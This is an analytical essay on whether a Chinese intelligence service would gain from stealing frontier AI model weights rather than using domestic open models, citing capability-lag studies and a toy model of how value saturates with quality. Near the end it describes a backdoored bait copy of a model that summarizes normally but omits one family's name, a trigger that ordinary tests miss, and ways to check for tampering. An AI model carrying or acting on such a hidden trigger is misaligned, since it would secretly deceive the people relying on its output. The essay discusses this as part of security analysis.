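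On 8 June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security published a warning about "relay services", the resellers that give Chinese developers access to foreign models not sold in China. It said that some of them keep users' data on their servers without adequate encryption, so the data could be leaked or sold (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). The notice was for the public and doesn't reveal the ministry's rules for its own staff. Anthropic thinks a contractor for Chinese state security probably ran the operation against Uyghurs in Syria. If so, that contractor was taking this risk.

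Renting a domestic model may not keep an agency's data in the country. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their customers' live conversations to its model Claude and kept the answers as training data. Some of those conversations contained sensitive information. If the allegation is true, a Chinese agency that used either company's chatbot to read its intercepts could have sent them to Anthropic without knowing it.

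A Chinese intelligence service would have gained little quality by renting a domestic model instead of downloading one. In the spring of 2026, Alibaba's rented Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1 on the index kept by Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, and Moonshot's downloadable Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. A service with its own chips therefore has little reason to rent, and its serious choice is between downloading a domestic model and stealing a foreign one.

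### What Chinese agencies use

Chinese agencies could buy software to analyse stolen e-mail before large language models spread. The contractor i-SOON, whose internal files leaked in February 2024, offered government customers a platform for analysing e-mail. A sales document shows what a company promised, but is poor evidence of how well its product worked.

The best public study of newer tools is *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report for the security company Recorded Future on China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). Haver concluded that the PLA had designed intelligence systems around generative AI and had probably bought some. She judged that the PLA and the defence industry had very likely built tools on both proprietary and open models, including foreign ones. Recorded Future drew on patents, procurement records, military newspapers and academic papers, which it cautions don't necessarily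 represent official policy. The report doesn't establish whether the foreign models were downloaded or accessed through accounts.

Procurement records also point toward domestic models. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, covering intelligence and surveillance among other fields. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, has documented dozens of PLA contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, according to Just Security. US officials have said that DeepSeek willingly supports China's military and intelligence operations. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a PLA unit could use them without the company's help, but that help would make it easier to adapt the model and fix faults.

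The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a Chinese company called Jing'an claimed to have located more than 100 US warships and recorded over 100,000 movements by cross-checking ship and flight data over a few days in early 2026. US officials and former analysts doubted that Chinese firms could penetrate stealth communications, but worried about the intent. Even if the claim is accurate, ordinary software can match positions in tables, so the claim is little evidence of what language models can do.

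Official policy favours domestic technology. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article in the journal of China's internet regulator that repeated President Xi Jinping's call for "self-reliance and self-strengthening" in AI, as translated in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a jump in hacking ability, and criticized foreign export controls and closed-source "ecosystems", according to Martin's *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026). He also warned that AI data mining and profiling could help foreign intelligence agencies collect sensitive information, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026).

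Chen did not mention China's own spying, and a minister who recommends self-reliance in public may still approve a theft in secret. But the policy makes domestic models the default for ordinary procurement, so somebody would have to argue for using a stolen one. That argument would depend on how far behind the domestic models are.

### How far the free models lag

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from three months in its earlier study. It measured the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, its researchers took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better, meaning that the open model beat it in at least 5% of resampled versions of the benchmark data.

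That is a lenient test. When the researchers required the open model's score to be higher outright, the lag grew to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, which they compare to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, models OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Other measurements give a range of lags.

| What the test measures | Lag of open models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
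| Benchmarks with public questions, 2026 | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models* |
| Benchmarks with private questions, 2026 | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models* |
| Hacking tasks, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | UK AI Security Institute |
| Hacking tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Understanding photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |

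The private-question figure comes from *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark. They recorded when closed and open models first passed each score on 17 benchmarks. The gap was nearly twice as long on benchmarks with secret questions. They think developers of open models either train on public questions by accident or tune their models to do well on them. They also found that the gap has grown since January 2025. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute found that the gap in hacking skills had shrunk from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

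No developer has trained on a spy agency's archive, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide to how models would perform on it. But they may exaggerate the gap between open and closed models. Testers who want to keep their questions secret run open models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty setups sometimes make a model perform worse. A spy agency that installs the weights itself could make the same mistakes. Closed developers also had some access to two of the private question sets, which would help their models reach each score sooner.

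None of these tests covers telephone Arabic, transliterated names or the relevance of intercepted messages. A general index averages over mathematics, coding, science and other subjects, so it can't show at which step of the work a better model would help. At most of the earlier steps, a specialized or fine-tuned open model matched or beat the general frontier models, which an average lag of four or eight months would not predict. The index is a better guide to the work of agents, which need several of these general skills at once. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the lag at six and a half months in late 2026.

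The UK's AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before everyone has the same abilities. For a thief, the lag is how long the stolen model stays better than a free one.

### When a better model stops mattering

The strongest argument against stealing a model is that its extra quality may be worth little. Once a model is good enough for a job, a better one adds almost nothing. An invented example shows how much this argument depends on how the value of the work changes with model quality.

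Let q be a model's quality in points, on a scale where 0 is useless for this kind of work. Let the value of the work run from 0 to 100, where 100 means everything a perfect reader would get out of the material. For sorting messages by subject, suppose the value flattens early:

value of sorting = 100 × (1 − e^(−q/10))

For answering long questions over the whole archive, suppose that it is still climbing steeply:

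value of long questions = 100 / (1 + e^((50 − q)/8))

Each row of the table is 8 points better than the one before, like the gap between open and closed models in Epoch's index.

| Model quality q | Value of sorting | Value of long questions |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 90.9 | 3.7 |
| 32 | 95.9 | 9.5 |
| 40 (the best free model) | 98.2 | 22.3 |
| 48 (the frontier model) | 99.2 | 43.8 |
| 56 (the next frontier model) | 99.6 | 67.9 |

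Stealing a frontier model is almost worthless for sorting, where the model adds one point to the value of the work, but very valuable for long questions, where the model adds more than 21 points and nearly doubles the value.

The advantage is also temporary. Suppose a service steals the frontier model on the day it comes out, and free models improve steadily until they match it six months later. Over those months, the stolen copy is ahead by an average of about 11 points of value on long questions and less than half a point on sorting. Its total benefit equals about three weeks of perfect work on long questions and less than one day on sorting. If the free models took ten months to catch up, the benefit on long questions would rise to about five weeks.

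After that the free model is better, unless the service steals again. If the service managed to steal every new version, it would stay ahead. With the free model at 48 and the frontier at 56, the service would lead by 24 points on long questions and by about half a point on sorting.

People who use these models for other work have noticed that, beyond some point, a better model adds little to some jobs. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. A commenter on the LessWrong post, who has access to both Claude Opus 4.6 and a small open Qwen model, sometimes chooses the small one when he wants to keep understanding the code, because it does the boring parts but forces him to supervise closely. An analyst who has to defend a report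 to a minister might prefer a smaller model for the same reason. These are opinions about programming, though, and nobody has published a measure of how a model's value for intelligence work changes with its capability.

### Work that keeps rewarding a better model

The argument for using a free model holds only if the job stays the same. If a service gets an agent that can reliably follow a smuggler through four databases, its analysts will start asking about whole networks, and a model that was adequate for the old questions may fail at the new ones. Smugglers who learn that software reads their calls may also speak more indirectly, and a filter that used to be adequate would start to miss them. In either case, a more capable model would again be much more useful than the free one.

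Encryption may be the most important case. According to Daily Sabah, the NSA said in early December 2026 that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, but a joint statement by US officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. The Free Press Journal reported that US officials had revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software able to break certain encryption standards. The NSA also warned that adversaries were already storing encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later.

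If a model could decrypt even a small part of that stored traffic, the service would gain far more than it could from better sorting, because it gets almost nothing from messages it can't read. The model would need to be better at codebreaking, since better reading ability wouldn't help. The service might do just as well to steal the codebreaking software or a description of the method, either of which would be much smaller than the model's weights. An ordinary domestic model could then sort the decrypted traffic.

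RAND's case for guarding model weights covers all dangerous uses of a stolen frontier model, including hacking and weapons as well as intelligence analysis. Developers spend vast amounts on chips, data and research to produce such a model, and anyone who copies its weights gets the result for only the cost of running it.

One weakness in the saturation argument is that a state might steal a model for hacking. Its intelligence service could then run the copy on an archive for the price of the chips, without having to justify the theft. The service would probably use the copy as a second filter and for long questions, and leave the first reading to something cheaper.

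If the service wanted a stolen model only to sort its archive, though, it would have to weigh the theft against other uses of the same hackers. A team able to break into one of the best-guarded AI companies could probably copy the mailboxes of several foreign ministries instead. A free model could sort that mail, and the new material may be worth more to the service than a slightly better analysis of what it already has.

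### What is wrong with a stolen copy

A stolen model contains no information about people, places or slang that appeared after its training ended, and it doesn't receive the developer's later improvements. The service can add some recent knowledge by connecting the model to a searchable archive or by fine-tuning it, but would have to do so without the developer's training tools or instructions. An open model becomes outdated in the same way, but its developer usually publishes a successor within months.

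The copy also comes without the developer's serving software. The thieves would have to adapt the model to their own chips and work out how the developer formats requests and tool calls, since a model may perform much worse when the format is unfamiliar. They could learn part of this by studying the commercial version. An unreleased model would have no commercial version to study and no published test scores to compare with their own, so they might run it badly for months without realizing it.

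Someone may also have tampered with the stolen weights. A developer that suspected an intrusion, or a government helping it, could plant an altered copy as bait. For example, the altered model might summarize messages normally but omit one family's name. A test on 10,000 ordinary messages would probably not include that name, so the service would find nothing wrong. There is no public evidence that any company has done this, but a cautious service would have to consider it.

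Open models carry a similar risk from their makers, but a service can check them more thoroughly. Makers usually publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the file, so the service can confirm that it has the same file as everyone else. Thousands of outsiders also test that file, and one may notice odd behaviour. The service could compare a stolen model's answers on harmless texts with those of the rented version. That would reveal a damaged or substituted copy, but not a change that takes effect only when a particular name comes up.

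The best check on a stolen model would be a second reading by an unrelated domestic model, as suggested for translations. Wherever the two disagree, a linguist has to decide which is right, and the weaker the domestic model is, the more of those disagreements will come from its own mistakes. A service with a strong domestic model could check the stolen model with less work from linguists, but it would also have less need for the stolen model.
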